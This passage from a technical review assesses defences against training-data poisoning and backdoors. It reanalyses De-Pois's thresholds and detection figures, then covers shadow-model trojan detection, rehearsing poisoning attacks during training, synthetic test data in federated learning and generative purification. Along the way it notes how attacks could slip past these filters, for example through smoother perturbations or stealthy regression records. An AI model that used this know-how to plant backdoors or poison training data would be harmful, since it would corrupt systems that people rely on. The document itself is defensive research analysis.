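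All this suggests that the mimic model is better understood as an outlier detector that takes the label into account. *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN* (2018) had already applied a Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty to finding anomalies. The conclusion of *De-Pois* expresses the hope that the work will help develop more efficient outlier detection.

This distinction affects which examples the defence removes. An outlier detector can only identify unusual examples, so it will tend to remove rare but clean ones and keep poison that looks normal. A true simulation of the target model might reveal that an ordinary-looking example would do damage in training.

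### Poison that lies close to real images

The claim that a clean model responds differently to poisoned data is plausible for crude attacks. For example, a classifier trained on clean data gives a low probability to the label "dog" for a picture of a frog. A regression model trained on accurate sales records predicts a high price for a seven-room house, far from the false price of zero in the poisoned record.

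Clean-label poison is harder to detect, because the image is nearly unchanged and the label is right. Suppose an attacker changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 steps out of 255. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the altered image lies at a distance of (8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74 from the original. If the critic stays within the slope limit, its score can therefore fall by at most 1.74. An average image scores only 0.41 above the CIFAR-10 threshold, so the limit does not rule out detection. If the attacker changed each value by a single step, the score could fall by at most 0.22, and an average image would always pass.

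The score would fall by 1.74 only if every pixel changed in exactly the direction that lowers it fastest, and the attacker has no reason to choose those directions. If the directions of the changes are unrelated to the critic's slope, and the slope is about 1 and roughly constant over this short distance, the score typically moves by only about 0.03, up or down. That is less than a tenth of the drop needed to push an average image below the threshold, so detection depends on whether the perturbations that mislead a classifier also lower the critic's score.

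The critic might give feature-collision poisons low scores. If the poison is a frog with the features of an aeroplane, a critic that had learned similar features would in effect be scoring an aeroplane labelled "frog". It would give this a low score if it had also learned to penalise wrong labels. The argument for this kind of poison therefore depends on the critic behaving like a classifier, which is doubtful.

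Gradient matching is a problem even for a perfect mimic, because its poisons need not resemble the target image in feature space. A model trained on clean data may well classify a poisoned frog image as a frog with full confidence. The damage appears only after a model has trained on the poisons, and De-Pois never trains a model on them.

The calculation above assumed that the critic obeys the slope limit, but it may not do so near real images. Wei and colleagues note that the gradient penalty applies only at the sampled points on the connecting lines. Early in training, these points can lie far from any real image, and the critic's slope near the real data often goes unchecked. The score there could react to a faint perturbation much more strongly than the limit allows, or not at all. Wei and colleagues add a term to the loss that keeps the score steady when a real image changes slightly.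 This made their generated images more realistic, but the same steadiness could make De-Pois's critic less sensitive to clean-label poison.

*De-Pois* gives the best evidence for its method on this point by comparing the scores of 12,000 clean and 12,000 clean-label poisoned images from CIFAR-10. The poisoned images tend to score lower, which supports the claim for that attack, but the reason for the lower scores is unclear. The critic may have detected the misleading features, or it may give lower scores to images with any kind of added noise. Adding random noise of the same size to clean images and scoring them would show which. If their scores fell just as far, an attacker could probably evade detection by using smoother perturbations.

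### The threshold on CIFAR-10

De-Pois sets its threshold without any poisoned examples. It scores the whole enlarged set, finds that the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, and computes

threshold = μ + z · σ

where μ is the mean of the scores, σ is their standard deviation, and z determines how far below the mean the cut lies. For CIFAR-10, μ = −0.5726 and σ = 0.2109. With z = −1.96, the threshold is −0.5726 − 1.96 × 0.2109 ≈ −0.986.

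With z = −1.96, De-Pois is expected to discard 2.5% of clean data, not the 5% implied by the significance level of 0.05 that *De-Pois* mistakenly states. In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, but half of them are above it, and De-Pois removes only low scores. Discarding 5% would require z = −1.645, which puts the threshold at about −0.920.

Because of the error, the defence removes less clean data than intended, but it also keeps any poison that scores between −0.986 and −0.920.

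### Expected false alarms

*De-Pois* defines the poisoning rate as the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. At a rate of 20%, a batch of 10,000 examples therefore contains about 1,667 poisoned and 8,333 clean. The table shows how many of the clean examples the defender would lose.

| Basis for the estimate | Threshold | Clean data discarded | Clean examples lost |
|---|---|---|---|
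| Normal distribution, z = −1.96 | −0.986 | 2.5% | 208 |
| Normal distribution, z = −1.645 | −0.920 | 5.0% | 417 |
| Reported results for clean-label poison | −0.986 | 6.2% | 517 |

For the last row, which covers clean-label poison on CIFAR-10 at this poisoning rate and with the default trusted set, *De-Pois* reports a recall of 0.938, an accuracy of 0.869 and an F1 score of 0.923. These figures are consistent only if "recall" means the share of clean examples that the defence keeps. The defence therefore discarded 6.2% of clean examples, about two and a half times what the normal distribution predicts.

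A likely explanation is that De-Pois sets the threshold with the same data that trained the critic. Networks often do better on their training data than on new data, which here would mean higher scores for the enlarged set than for equally clean images the critic has never processed. When Gulrajani and colleagues trained large Wasserstein GANs on only 1,000 handwritten digits, the critic's loss on those digits diverged from its loss on unseen ones, a sign of overfitting. De-Pois's critic trains on 50,000 images, but 40,000 are synthetic and derive from the other 10,000. The synthetic images may also differ from real ones in ways that affect the score. If unseen clean images score only 0.09 lower on average, with the same spread, the expected loss of clean images rises from 2.5% to 6.2%.

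A defender could avoid both problems by holding back some trusted images from the first two stages. Setting the threshold at the 50th-lowest score among 1,000 of these images would discard about 5% of clean data, plus or minus 0.7 percentage points, whether or not the scores follow a normal distribution. However, the first two stages would have a tenth fewer trusted images.

The false alarms may also fall unevenly across classes, because nothing in the loss makes scores comparable between classes. If one constant is added to the scores of all ships and another to the scores of all frogs, the constants cancel in the first two terms of L, as long as each label is as common among the generated images as in the enlarged set. The gradient penalty doesn't change either, because it measures only how the score varies with the image. *Multiscale Generative Models* (2022) explains that implementations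 leave class labels out of the penalty because a discrete label has no gradient, and *About exchanging expectation and supremum for conditional Wasserstein GANs* (2021) gives a mathematical justification for limiting the slope in the image alone. Leaving the labels out is acceptable for training a generator, but if clean ships happened to score one standard deviation below the overall average, with the usual spread, De-Pois would discard about 17% of them. Computing a separate threshold for each class would solve this.

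In regression, where the label is a number such as a price rather than a class, *Multiscale Generative Models* includes the label in the penalty. De-Pois's formula leaves it out, so it doesn't limit how sharply the score can change with the price, even though an attacker can falsify the price.

False alarms matter more when poison is rare. With one poisoned example for every five clean, a defence that caught every poison and discarded 2.5% of clean data would remove 1,875 of the 10,000 examples, and 11% of the removed examples would be clean. Targeted attacks use much less poison. If an attacker altered 500 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, the same defence would discard about 1,240 clean images as well as the poisoned ones, so at least 71% of the images it removed would be clean.

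## How well the mimic model detected poisoned data

Losing 6.2% of the clean data may be acceptable if the critic catches most of the poison. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), who designed De-Pois, report accuracy and F1 scores "over 0.9 on average" against four kinds of attack. However, their results table shows lower averages and suggests that half or more of the poison got through in two of the attacks.

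### The 2021 experiments

The four attacks were:

- clean-label poison, tested on CIFAR-10;
- GAN-made poison, where a generator produces the poisoned examples;
- label flipping, tested on Fourclass;
- regression poison, false records added to house-price data.

Chen and colleagues tested several poisoning rates and ran each experiment five times. They compared De-Pois with five existing defences, including Deep k-NN for clean-label poison. The defences for regression included TRIM, which repeatedly refits the model to the records closest to the current fit, and Sever, which removes examples whose training gradients stand out.

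With the default trusted set, a fifth of the training data, De-Pois scored as follows:

| Attack | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-label | 0.869 | 0.923 |
| GAN-made | 0.783 | 0.703 |
| Label flipping | 0.929 | 0.954 |
| Regression | 0.838 | 0.910 |

Accuracy averages about 0.855 and F1 about 0.87. Both exceed 0.9 only for label flipping. The headline figure does not match these results, though it may average over a different set of experiments.

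### How much of the poison De-Pois caught

Neither accuracy nor F1 directly gives the share of poisoned examples detected. Accuracy counts clean and poisoned examples together, and F1 depends on which class counts as "positive", which Chen and colleagues do not specify. The rest of this reconstruction is arithmetic on their published figures, and they do not claim it themselves.

Let E be the share of test examples that De-Pois classified wrongly, which is one minus the accuracy. Let TP be the share that were positive and that it classified correctly. Then

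F1 = 2TP / (2TP + E), so TP = F1 · E / (2(1 − F1))

For clean-label poison, E is 0.131 and TP is about 0.785, so correctly classified positives made up about 78.5% of the test set. At a poisoning rate of 20%, with one poisoned example for every five clean ones, only a sixth of the data is poisoned. The positives must therefore be the clean examples. If they were the poisoned ones, most of the test set would have to be poison, which would be an unusual way to test a filter.

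The regression result, a TP of about 0.819, fits the same interpretation. So for both attacks, a high F1 mainly shows that De-Pois kept the clean data. The next table converts the results into counts for a batch of 10,000 examples at a poisoning rate of 20%, with a last row for a filter that removes nothing.

| | Clean kept | Clean discarded | Poison caught | Poison missed | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
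| De-Pois, clean-label | 7,816 | 517 | 874 | 793 | 0.869 | 0.923 |
| De-Pois, regression | 8,190 | 143 | 190 | 1,477 | 0.838 | 0.910 |
| No filter | 8,333 | 0 | 0 | 1,667 | 0.833 | 0.909 |

On this reading, De-Pois caught about half of the clean-label poison. After filtering, poison would make up 9% of the remaining data, down from 17%. That might be enough to stop some attacks, judging by SAGE's results on Tiny ImageNet, but an attacker who expects to lose half the poison can sometimes compensate by adding twice as much.

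The regression result is much weaker. De-Pois caught between a tenth and an eighth of the false records, and its scores were almost identical to those of a filter that removes nothing. The counts in that row are approximate, because rounding in the published scores would alone allow a detection rate anywhere from 7% to 16%. De-Pois might still have helped if the few records it caught were the most damaging ones, since a single extreme record can pull a fitted line a long way. Whether this happened can't be determined from the detection scores.

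### Results that do not fit

By the same calculation, the share of positives in each test set is at least TP and at most TP + E. It reaches TP + E only if every error was a misclassified positive.

| Attack | Possible share of positives |
|---|---|
| Clean-label | 79–92% |
| GAN-made | 26–47% |
| Label flipping | 74–81% |
| Regression | 82–98% |

If clean examples are the positives and the poisoning rate is 20%, the share should be 83% in every row. Label flipping comes close, since rounding extends its upper limit to about 82% and averaging F1 over five runs could account for the remaining gap. A poisoning rate of about 30% would also fit.

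The row for GAN-made poison implies that positives made up neither five-sixths nor one-sixth of the test set, so switching which class counts as positive does not explain it. The results for the rival defences imply other shares. Chen and colleagues may have used different mixtures of clean and poisoned data for different tests, computed F1 in more than one way, or made a mistake in the table. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, so the estimates for clean-label and regression poison are only a plausible reading of part of the table.

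Whichever class counts as positive, De-Pois caught at least 70% of the flipped labels and classified far more examples correctly than a filter that gave every example the same verdict. The Fourclass result is the best supported of the four, although the dataset is easy.

De-Pois seems to have been more effective against GAN-made poison than against regression poison, even though its scores on GAN-made poison are the lowest in the table. Positives made up 26–47% of the GAN test set, so a filter that labelled every sample the same way could reach an accuracy of at most 74%, and De-Pois reached 78%. For regression, such a filter could reach up to 83.3%, and De-Pois reached 83.8%.

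Poison made by a GAN should be hard for an outlier detector to catch. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes two attacks of this kind. In pGAN, by Muñoz-González and colleagues, the generator learns to make examples that raise the victim's error while escaping detection. DeepPoison uses a GAN to hide misleading features in pictures of faces. With 7% of the training data poisoned, DeepPoison succeeded in up to 91.74% of attempts, and two anomaly detectors lowered its success rate by at most about ten percentage points. De-Pois was not one of those detectors, but it also assumes that poison looks unusual.

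### Rival defences, ablation and CIFAR-100

In the 2021 comparisons, some specialised defences did better than De-Pois on the kind of poison they were designed for. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect may still prefer De-Pois if it is fairly good against all of them, but the regression result casts doubt on whether it is.

The margins between De-Pois and other defences are also hard to interpret. A filter that removes nothing has an accuracy of 0.833 when a sixth of the examples are poisoned and 0.5 when half are. If the test sets contained different shares of poison, that alone could explain a difference of a few points between two defences. The attack settings matter too, as the detection rate reported in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-Label Data Poisoning Attacks* fell when Han and colleagues changed them.

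*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) describes an attack with an adjustable setting, α, that controls how detectable the false records are. In tests on linear regression and neural networks, TRIM, Sever and Huber regression, which limits the influence of points far from the fitted line, all protected poorly against the stealthy versions of the attack. Outperforming TRIM or Sever is therefore weak evidence that a defence would protect a regression model today. The study did not include De-Pois, but its critic seems to have missed most of the regression poison in 2021 and would probably not do better against records chosen to look ordinary.

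In an ablation, which tests what each part of De-Pois contributes, replacing the Wasserstein GAN with an ordinary one lowered accuracy by at least five points. A five-point drop would take the clean-label accuracy from 0.869 to 0.819, which is below the score for removing nothing, so De-Pois had little room above that baseline.

The defence did worse on CIFAR-100, which has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes. With a trusted set of 20%, both GANs have to learn what each class looks like from 100 images instead of 1,000, so the drop is unsurprising. The CIFAR-100 result is the more relevant guide for the many practical datasets that have more classes than CIFAR-10 and fewer trusted images of each.

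### Tests by other researchers

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the four original experiments. Later papers mostly repeat the original figures. The 2022 survey includes De-Pois in a table compiled from the literature, and Han and colleagues cite its reported results when they discuss how much trusted data such defences need. Two smaller studies provide evidence on whether the approach works, and both used only handwritten digits from MNIST.

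Anani and colleagues built a De-Pois critic and used it to screen altered digits. Most of their paper covers attackers who know about the critic, but as a baseline they also tested one who doesn't. This attacker uses the fast gradient sign method, which raises or lowers every pixel by the same amount, whichever most increases the classifier's error. In the headline results, the critic flagged only 35% of the altered digits when the attacker had full access to the classifier, and 32% when the attacker had to work from a copy trained on the classifier's outputs.

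These figures are poor for an attack not designed to deceive the critic, but they are not a direct test of poisoning. Anani and colleagues designed the images to fool an already trained classifier and measured whether it misclassified them, not how they would affect a model trained on them. A perturbation that works well as poison could affect the critic's score differently.

The critic flagged more of the digits as the alterations grew, until each pixel had changed by more than about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Beyond that it flagged fewer, even though the noise was obvious to the eye. We would expect this if the critic's training leaves its scores undetermined for images far from both the real and the generated ones. A filter that catches moderate noise but misses extreme noise needs a second check, even a crude one, for inputs that look nothing like the data.

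*Dirty and Clean-Label attack detection using GAN discriminators* (Smutny, 2025) tested the same basic idea without De-Pois. Smutny trained an ordinary GAN for each of the ten digits, using 1,000 clean images per digit, then discarded the generators and used the discriminators to score new images. A discriminator trained only on fours, for example, should give a low score to an image labelled "4" that shows something else.

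To test this, Smutny gave each discriminator 500 images of its own digit and 4,500 images of the other nine, all labelled as its own. The discriminator for zeros clearly separated zeros from the other digits. Most of the others did so less cleanly, and the one for fours scored ones and nines higher than real fours, which Smutny attributes to the features these digits share. An attacker could label any number of ones or nines as "4" and the filter would let them through. If the same happens in De-Pois, errors will concentrate in pairs of similar classes, where wrong labels are also hardest for a person to notice, and an average over all classes would hide the problem.

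In a second test, Smutny gave each discriminator 2,000 correctly labelled images of its own digit, half of them with an added perturbation. He set the threshold at the average score of a separate group of clean images. All ten discriminators caught every altered image once the perturbation reached a strength of 0.2 to 0.3. With a default threshold of zero, they were poor at detecting perturbations weaker than 0.1.

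Smutny got the perfect detection rate with a strict threshold and strong perturbations. His threshold, the average clean score, discards roughly half of all clean images. De-Pois avoids this by setting its threshold almost two standard deviations lower. A discriminator whose scores were unrelated to the perturbation would also flag about half of the altered images at Smutny's threshold, so only rates well above 50% are evidence that a discriminator detects the perturbation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a perturbation strength of 0.2 corresponds to 51 steps out of 255, over six times the 8-step limit common in clean-label attacks. Yet when Smutny trained a small classifier on poisoned digits, even a strength of 0.01 had some effect. He recommends using discriminators as a first layer of screening alongside other methods.

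Smutny's discriminators caught all the strongly altered digits, while the critic built by Anani and colleagues missed most of them. The threshold probably explains much of this difference, but the two studies also used different networks, training losses and perturbations. A fair comparison would apply both filters to the same images, with each threshold set to discard the same share of clean data.

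De-Pois is also difficult to compare with newer defences because researchers now tend to measure different things. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025), for example, poisons 1% of CIFAR-10 and reports how often the attack succeeds after training. Without a defence, its three clean-label attacks succeed in 44–46% of attempts. The De-Pois results do not include this rate, but they allow a rough estimate of what the filter would remove. If it caught about 260 of the 500 poisoned images and discarded 6.2% of the 49,500 clean ones (about 3,070), more than nine in ten of the removed images would be clean, and about 240 poisoned images would remain. Finding out whether those are enough for the attack to work would require training models on the remaining data.

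A defender who has some known poisons can reduce this uncertainty. Han and colleagues point out that incident investigations and manual inspection produce both confirmed poisons and confirmed clean examples, but that existing defences use only the clean ones. By scoring even 50 known poisons with the De-Pois critic, a defender could estimate the share of that kind of poison it catches, with a standard error of about seven percentage points.

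## Simulating poisoned training and testing models on synthetic data

De-Pois simulates a clean model and looks for data that do not fit it. A defender can instead simulate the attack by deliberately poisoning models or training batches and learning from the result. In federated learning, where the server never receives the training data, the defender can also test participants' model updates on artificial data that it generates. A simulation covers only the conditions its designer included, so the value of these defences depends on how well they work under other conditions.

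### Shadow models

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, consider someone who has obtained a trained model and wants to know whether it contains a backdoor. This defender has no access to the model's training data and can only send it inputs and read the output probabilities. They also have a small clean dataset. In the experiments it was 2% of the available training data, while the attacker had 50%. The method has five steps:

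1. Train 2,048 clean models on the small dataset, each from different random starting weights. These and the models in the next step are called shadow models.
2. Train 2,048 backdoored models, each with a randomly chosen trigger, target class and share of poisoned data (between 5% and 50%).
3. Send the same ten inputs to all 4,096 models and record the outputs. For a task with ten classes, this gives 100 numbers per model.
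4. Train a small network, the meta-classifier, to tell from these numbers whether a model has a backdoor. Gradient descent adjusts the ten inputs at the same time, so that clean and backdoored models respond to them as differently as possible.
5. Send the ten inputs to the suspect model and give its outputs to the meta-classifier.

A single formula generates all the simulated triggers:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − α) · t + α · x)

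Here x is the clean image, t is the trigger pattern, m is 1 for the pixels that the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere, and α is the trigger's transparency. When α = 0 and the trigger covers a small area, it is an opaque patch. When α = 0.9 and the trigger covers the whole image, it is a faint overlay. For example, a pixel of value 0.2 under a trigger pixel of value 1 becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

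Xu and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC averaged 97% across nine tests on images, speech, electricity records and film reviews, compared with 50% for guessing. The shadow models were much worse classifiers than the models under test (39% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 61%), but they still showed what a backdoor does to a model's outputs.

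The simulated attacks contributed most of this performance. Xu and colleagues also trained a version on clean shadow models alone, which makes it an outlier detector for models. On MNIST, its AUC was 62% for patch triggers, compared with 99.8% for the full method, and it did no better than guessing on overlay triggers. On the electricity data, it matched the full method for overlays. Outlier detection can therefore fail badly on some tasks, which is also a concern for De-Pois.

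For attacks outside the simulation, the results were as follows. The top row gives the AUC for attacks that resemble the simulated ones.

| Difference from the simulation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8–100% | 92–95% |
| Five larger trigger shapes, such as a heart | 97–99.9% | 89–98% |
| Trigger shifts every class to the next one | 99.9% | 99% |
| Attacker retrains a finished model, without its training data | 100% | 99% |
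| Backdoor stays dormant until the user fine-tunes the model | 99% | 93% |
| Shadow models use a different dataset | 99–99.6% | 83–94% |

This is good evidence that the method extends beyond the attacks it simulates, especially since the dormant backdoor was published after Xu and colleagues first proposed the method. The method was less accurate on unfamiliar network architectures. In a test on photographs of cats and dogs, they trained shadow models with five architectures and tested models with a sixth, and the AUC was between 81% and 90%. Each AUC comes from only 16 clean and 16 backdoored models, so its standard error is six to eight percentage points.

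The attacks in the table are similar in that each plants a fixed pattern that changes the model's answer on many inputs. The adjusted queries for MNIST seem to concentrate on small local patterns, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the small patches in most of the simulated attacks. They did not test clean-label backdoors or targeted clean-label poison. Ten general queries are unlikely to reveal a poisoned model that errs on only one photograph.

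An attacker who knew the meta-classifier and its queries could always evade the basic version. A version that draws the meta-classifier's weights at random and re-tunes the queries for those weights kept an average AUC of about 89% under such attacks.

### Rehearsing attacks during training

Shadow models help a defender reject a poisoned model but not train a good one on suspect data. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) address the second problem by deliberately poisoning training batches and training the model to withstand the poison. The method needs no trusted set and adapts adversarial training, in which a model is trained on inputs altered to mislead it.

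A targeted attacker looks for poisoned images P that minimise

L(x, a; θ(P))

where x is the target image, a is the wrong label that the attacker wants for it, θ(P) stands for the model's weights after training on P, and L is the loss. The defender doesn't know x, so the method picks new stand-in targets in every batch. Suppose a batch has 100 images:

1. The method randomly assigns about 75 images to act as poison and the other 25 to act as targets.
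2. It finds the most common label among the 75, for instance "ship", and uses it as the wrong label for the targets.
3. It alters the 75 images slightly so that training on them would push the model towards classifying the 25 targets as ships. With gradient matching as the rehearsed attack, this takes five small steps, compared with 250 in the original attack.
4. The model trains on all 100 images, including the altered ones, with their original labels.

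Five steps are enough because the defender can calculate the alterations on the actual model at its current stage of training, whereas a real attacker has to use a substitute model.

The table shows the poison success rate on models trained against simulations of either the attack they later faced or gradient matching alone. The real attackers knew about the defence and adapted to it where possible.

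| Attack | Part of the network trained | No defence | Rehearsed the same attack | Rehearsed gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaPoison | All, from scratch | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Bullseye polytope | All, from a pretrained model | 80% | 0% | 8% |
| Bullseye polytope | Last layer | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Feature collision | Last layer | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer | 56% | 25% | 3% |

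MetaPoison designs its poison by simulating several steps of the victim's training. The hidden-trigger backdoor makes faint changes to the training images and adds its patch only to test images. Simulating gradient matching during training worked against both, and in three of the five rows it gave a lower attack success rate than simulating the attack itself. Most of these differences are too small to rank the two options, because Geiping and colleagues ran only about 20 trials per setting. An attack with a true success rate of 14% would fail in all 20 trials about one time in twenty. The drop from the undefended rates, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

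Plots of the network's features suggest how the defence works against bullseye polytope, which surrounds the target with poisons. In a defended model, fewer poisons get close to the target, and the model classifies the ones that do as members of the target's class, in effect treating their labels as mistakes.

Like the rehearsed attack, the attacks in the table all make small changes across an image. Geiping and colleagues tested opaque patches separately, placing a 4 × 4 trigger on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. One trigger was a noisy checkerboard and the other a small Firefox logo. The figures are again poison success rates.

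| Patches rehearsed in training | Checkerboard trigger | Logo trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 80% |
| Random noise | 30% | 66% |
| Patches optimised to do the most damage | 63% | 80% |
| Pieces of other training images | 26% | 26% |

A model trained on noise patches resisted noise but not the logo. Pieces of ordinary photographs contain both textures and shapes, and training with them worked equally well against both triggers. Searching for the most damaging patch took six hours instead of about 17 minutes and achieved almost nothing. For patches, then, the variety of the simulated attacks mattered more than their strength. Geiping and colleagues did not report whether a model trained against gradient matching also resists patches, which a defender who doesn't know the attack would most want to know.

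The results with image pieces also suggest that the method is similar to ordinary data augmentation. Pasting a piece of one training image into another is a standard augmentation called CutMix. Geiping and colleagues show that two other common augmentations, which blend pairs of images or cover part of an image with a grey square, are also special cases of their method. Standard augmentations can therefore provide some of the benefit without simulating an attacker.

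Specialised filters can still outperform rehearsal on attacks that suit them. Against bullseye polytope with only the last layer retrained, Activation Clustering reduced the success rate to zero with almost no loss of accuracy, while rehearsal left it at 10% and lowered accuracy by about three points. However, the filter used the exact number of poisons, which a real defender would not know. Rehearsal also had to be intensive, since the attack still succeeded 70% of the time when only half of each batch acted as poison.

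### Synthetic test data in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. In each round, the server sends the current model to some clients, each trains it on its own data, and the server averages the models that come back. A malicious client can poison its data or return harmful weights. The server could detect harmful updates by testing every returned model on clean examples, but it often has none.

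A generative model can supply the test data. In *Detecting and mitigating poisoning attacks in federated learning using generative adversarial networks*, the server uses a GAN to produce test data during training and removes clients whose models score poorly. In *FedGuard*, the clients train the generator. According to Bellafqira, Coatrieux and colleagues in *FedCAM*, each FedGuard client trains both the shared model and a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an example into a few numbers and reconstructs it using its label. The client returns the model and the decoder, the half of the autoencoder that reconstructs examples. The server feeds random numbers and labels into the decoders to make a test set, then excludes the models that do badly on it.

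*FedGuard* reports success in experiments with 100 clients, up to half of them malicious. This is impressive because malicious clients supply decoders too, and can use them to put mislabelled examples into the test set. Bellafqira and colleagues object that FedGuard requires a lot of communication and computing from clients, and that the synthetic examples could reveal private data.

Zafar, Teixeira and Toor (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, avoid both problems by training the generator on the server without any data. The generator G minimises

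E[ℓ(w(G(z | y)), y)]

where w is the current shared model, z is random noise, y is a label, and ℓ is the classification loss. In other words, it learns to make inputs that the shared model classifies as y. They need not look like anything to a person. Although Zafar and colleagues call this a conditional GAN, the shared model stays fixed while the generator trains, so no contest takes place. The server then scores each returned model on these inputs and, in the version shown below, keeps those that do better than the round's average.

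The table shows the shared model's accuracy when no clients are malicious and when 30% are. The accuracy with malicious clients is a range across four attacks: random updates, flipped labels, reversed updates, and updates designed to pull against the honest average. The geometric median combines updates in a way that limits the influence of outliers.

| Dataset and how clients' data compare | Averaging, no attack | Filter, no attack | Averaging, attacked | Geometric median, attacked | Filter, attacked |
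|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, similar | 88% | 88% | 10–60% | 10–86% | 87–88% |
| CIFAR-10, very uneven | 69% | 71% | 10–33% | 10–42% | 41–67% |
| Fashion-MNIST, similar | 89% | 89% | 10% | 10% | 88–89% |
| Fashion-MNIST, very uneven | 85% | 10% | 10% | 10–80% | 10% |

When clients have similar data, the filter is close to perfect. Because it tests updates on synthetic data, it can also reject malicious ones when attackers form a majority in a round, unlike methods that depend on an honest majority. The server picks ten of the 100 clients in each round, so with 30 malicious clients the attackers should form a majority in about eight of the 200 rounds, and one such round can ruin a model protected only by those methods.

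The last row contradicts the claim by Zafar and colleagues that their adaptive filter preserves high accuracy with very uneven data. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the model did no better than guessing with the filter, even when every client was honest. A client whose data include only shoes and bags will probably do badly on synthetic shirts, so the filter will reject it. The error may then grow, because the next round's test inputs come from a shared model that lacks the rejected clients' contributions. This is a serious weakness because real clients often have uneven data, although Zafar and colleagues report stable results at intermediate levels of unevenness.

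These filters do not simulate any attack, so they can catch new ones that make a model perform worse on the test inputs. A backdoor is designed to avoid this, so a backdoored model should pass unless the generator happens to produce the trigger. Zafar and colleagues tested four attacks, and *FedGuard* tested label flipping, sign flipping, additive noise and identical-value attacks. None of these was a backdoor, so the results provide little evidence about how well the filters catch backdoors.

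Two other methods examine models' internal outputs rather than their accuracy. FedCAM compares the activations that each returned model produces on a small set of images known only to the server, and uses a conditional variational autoencoder to flag unusual ones. Bellafqira and colleagues report that it defends against backdoors better than an earlier method that examines the weights, but they tested it only on MNIST with similar data for every client. *FedMID* (2024) produces the internal outputs from random noise, with no trained generator. Zafar and colleagues did not include FedMID in their comparison, so it is unclear how much their generator improves on plain noise.

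*SD-CSFL* (Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues, 2026) aims to handle both manipulated updates and backdoors when clients have uneven data. It uses reference data made with Stable Diffusion V2, a public image generator, and ChatGPT-3.5. Malicious clients therefore cannot influence the generator, unlike in FedGuard, and a damaged shared model cannot distort it. However, the defender has to trust models trained on data scraped from the web, and needs a task for which those models can produce realistic examples.

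## Cleaning every training example with a generative model

A defender using a purifier such as PureGen rewrites every training example with a generative model, keeps the original labels, and trains an ordinary classifier on the result. This avoids the hardest part of filtering, which is deciding which examples are poisoned.

### Rewriting instead of removing

According to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), defences that act during training either identify poisoned data or neutralise it. A filter such as De-Pois has to identify poisoned data, so it misses some and discards some clean data.

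A purifier rewrites every training image without first identifying which ones are poisoned. If an attacker has altered 500 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, the purifier rewrites all 50,000 in the same way to remove the perturbations, and the 49,500 clean images each lose a little detail. Instead of setting a threshold, as a filter requires, the defender must choose how strongly to rewrite the images. If the purifier changes them too little, the perturbations survive, but if it changes them too much, the images may no longer show what their labels say. A bad choice of strength affects every image in the dataset, whereas a filter with a bad threshold loses some of the images.

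"Purification" has a second meaning in this literature. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses "dataset purification" to mean removing malicious samples, which is filtering in this report's terms.

The idea of rewriting examples came from defences against attackers who alter test images to mislead a trained classifier. *Stochastic Security* (Hill, 2020) cleaned such images with an energy-based model. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) did the same with a diffusion model, and *NADD* (2026) is a recent method of that type.

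PureGen purifies the training data instead of the test inputs. A purifier for test inputs has to process every input for as long as the classifier is in use, whereas PureGen processes the training set once. The trained classifier then receives unpurified inputs, so a backdoor trigger reaches it intact. The defence works only if the classifier never learned to respond to that trigger.

### Noisy steps towards lower energy

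PureGen has an energy-based version and a diffusion version. Pooladzandi, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PureEBM*, present the energy-based one alone.

To train the energy-based model, Bhat and colleagues repeatedly lower the energy of real images and raise the energy of images the model generates. Training settles when the two effects balance. For experiments on CIFAR-10, they train on about 70,000 unlabelled images from the ImageNet part of CINIC-10, a dataset with the same ten classes. These images serve as the trusted set, though a later test used poisoned ones. The set is seven times as large as De-Pois's default trusted set, but its images need no labels and can come from a different source than the suspect data.

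The purifier then changes each training image x in many small steps. One step, called a Langevin update, is

x′ = x − Δτ · ∇G(x) + √(2Δτ) · ε

where G(x) is the energy, Δτ is the step size, and ε is fresh random noise drawn independently for each pixel value. The gradient ∇G(x) has one entry per pixel value and points in the direction in which the energy rises fastest. Subtracting it moves the image towards lower energy. The constant Z from the formula for p(x) does not affect the gradient, which is convenient because nobody can compute Z for images.

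Without the noise, every image would move to the nearest low point and stay there, so similar images would become identical. With noise scaled this way to the step size, a very long run visits each image roughly in proportion to its probability p(x).

This removes changes faster in directions where the energy rises more steeply. Suppose the energy in one direction is k·u²/2, where u is the distance from the lowest point. Ignoring the noise, each step multiplies u by 1 − kΔτ. If kΔτ is 0.02 in a steep direction and 0.001 in a gentle one, then after 150 steps 5% of a displacement remains in the steep direction and 86% in the gentle one. After 1,000 steps, almost nothing remains in the steep direction and 37% remains in the gentle one.

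Natural images hardly vary in steep directions, such as faint static over a smooth sky, but vary a lot in gentle ones, such as the shade of the background. The purifier therefore quickly removes perturbations that look unlike anything in ordinary images. It removes real detail at the same rate as a perturbation in the same direction.

Hill explains the method through two properties of such runs. Long runs are memoryless, meaning that the result eventually no longer depends on the starting image, so any perturbation disappears. They are also metastable, meaning that an image stays close to its original kind for a long time before drifting to another. Purification has to stop after the perturbation disappears but before the image drifts to another kind.

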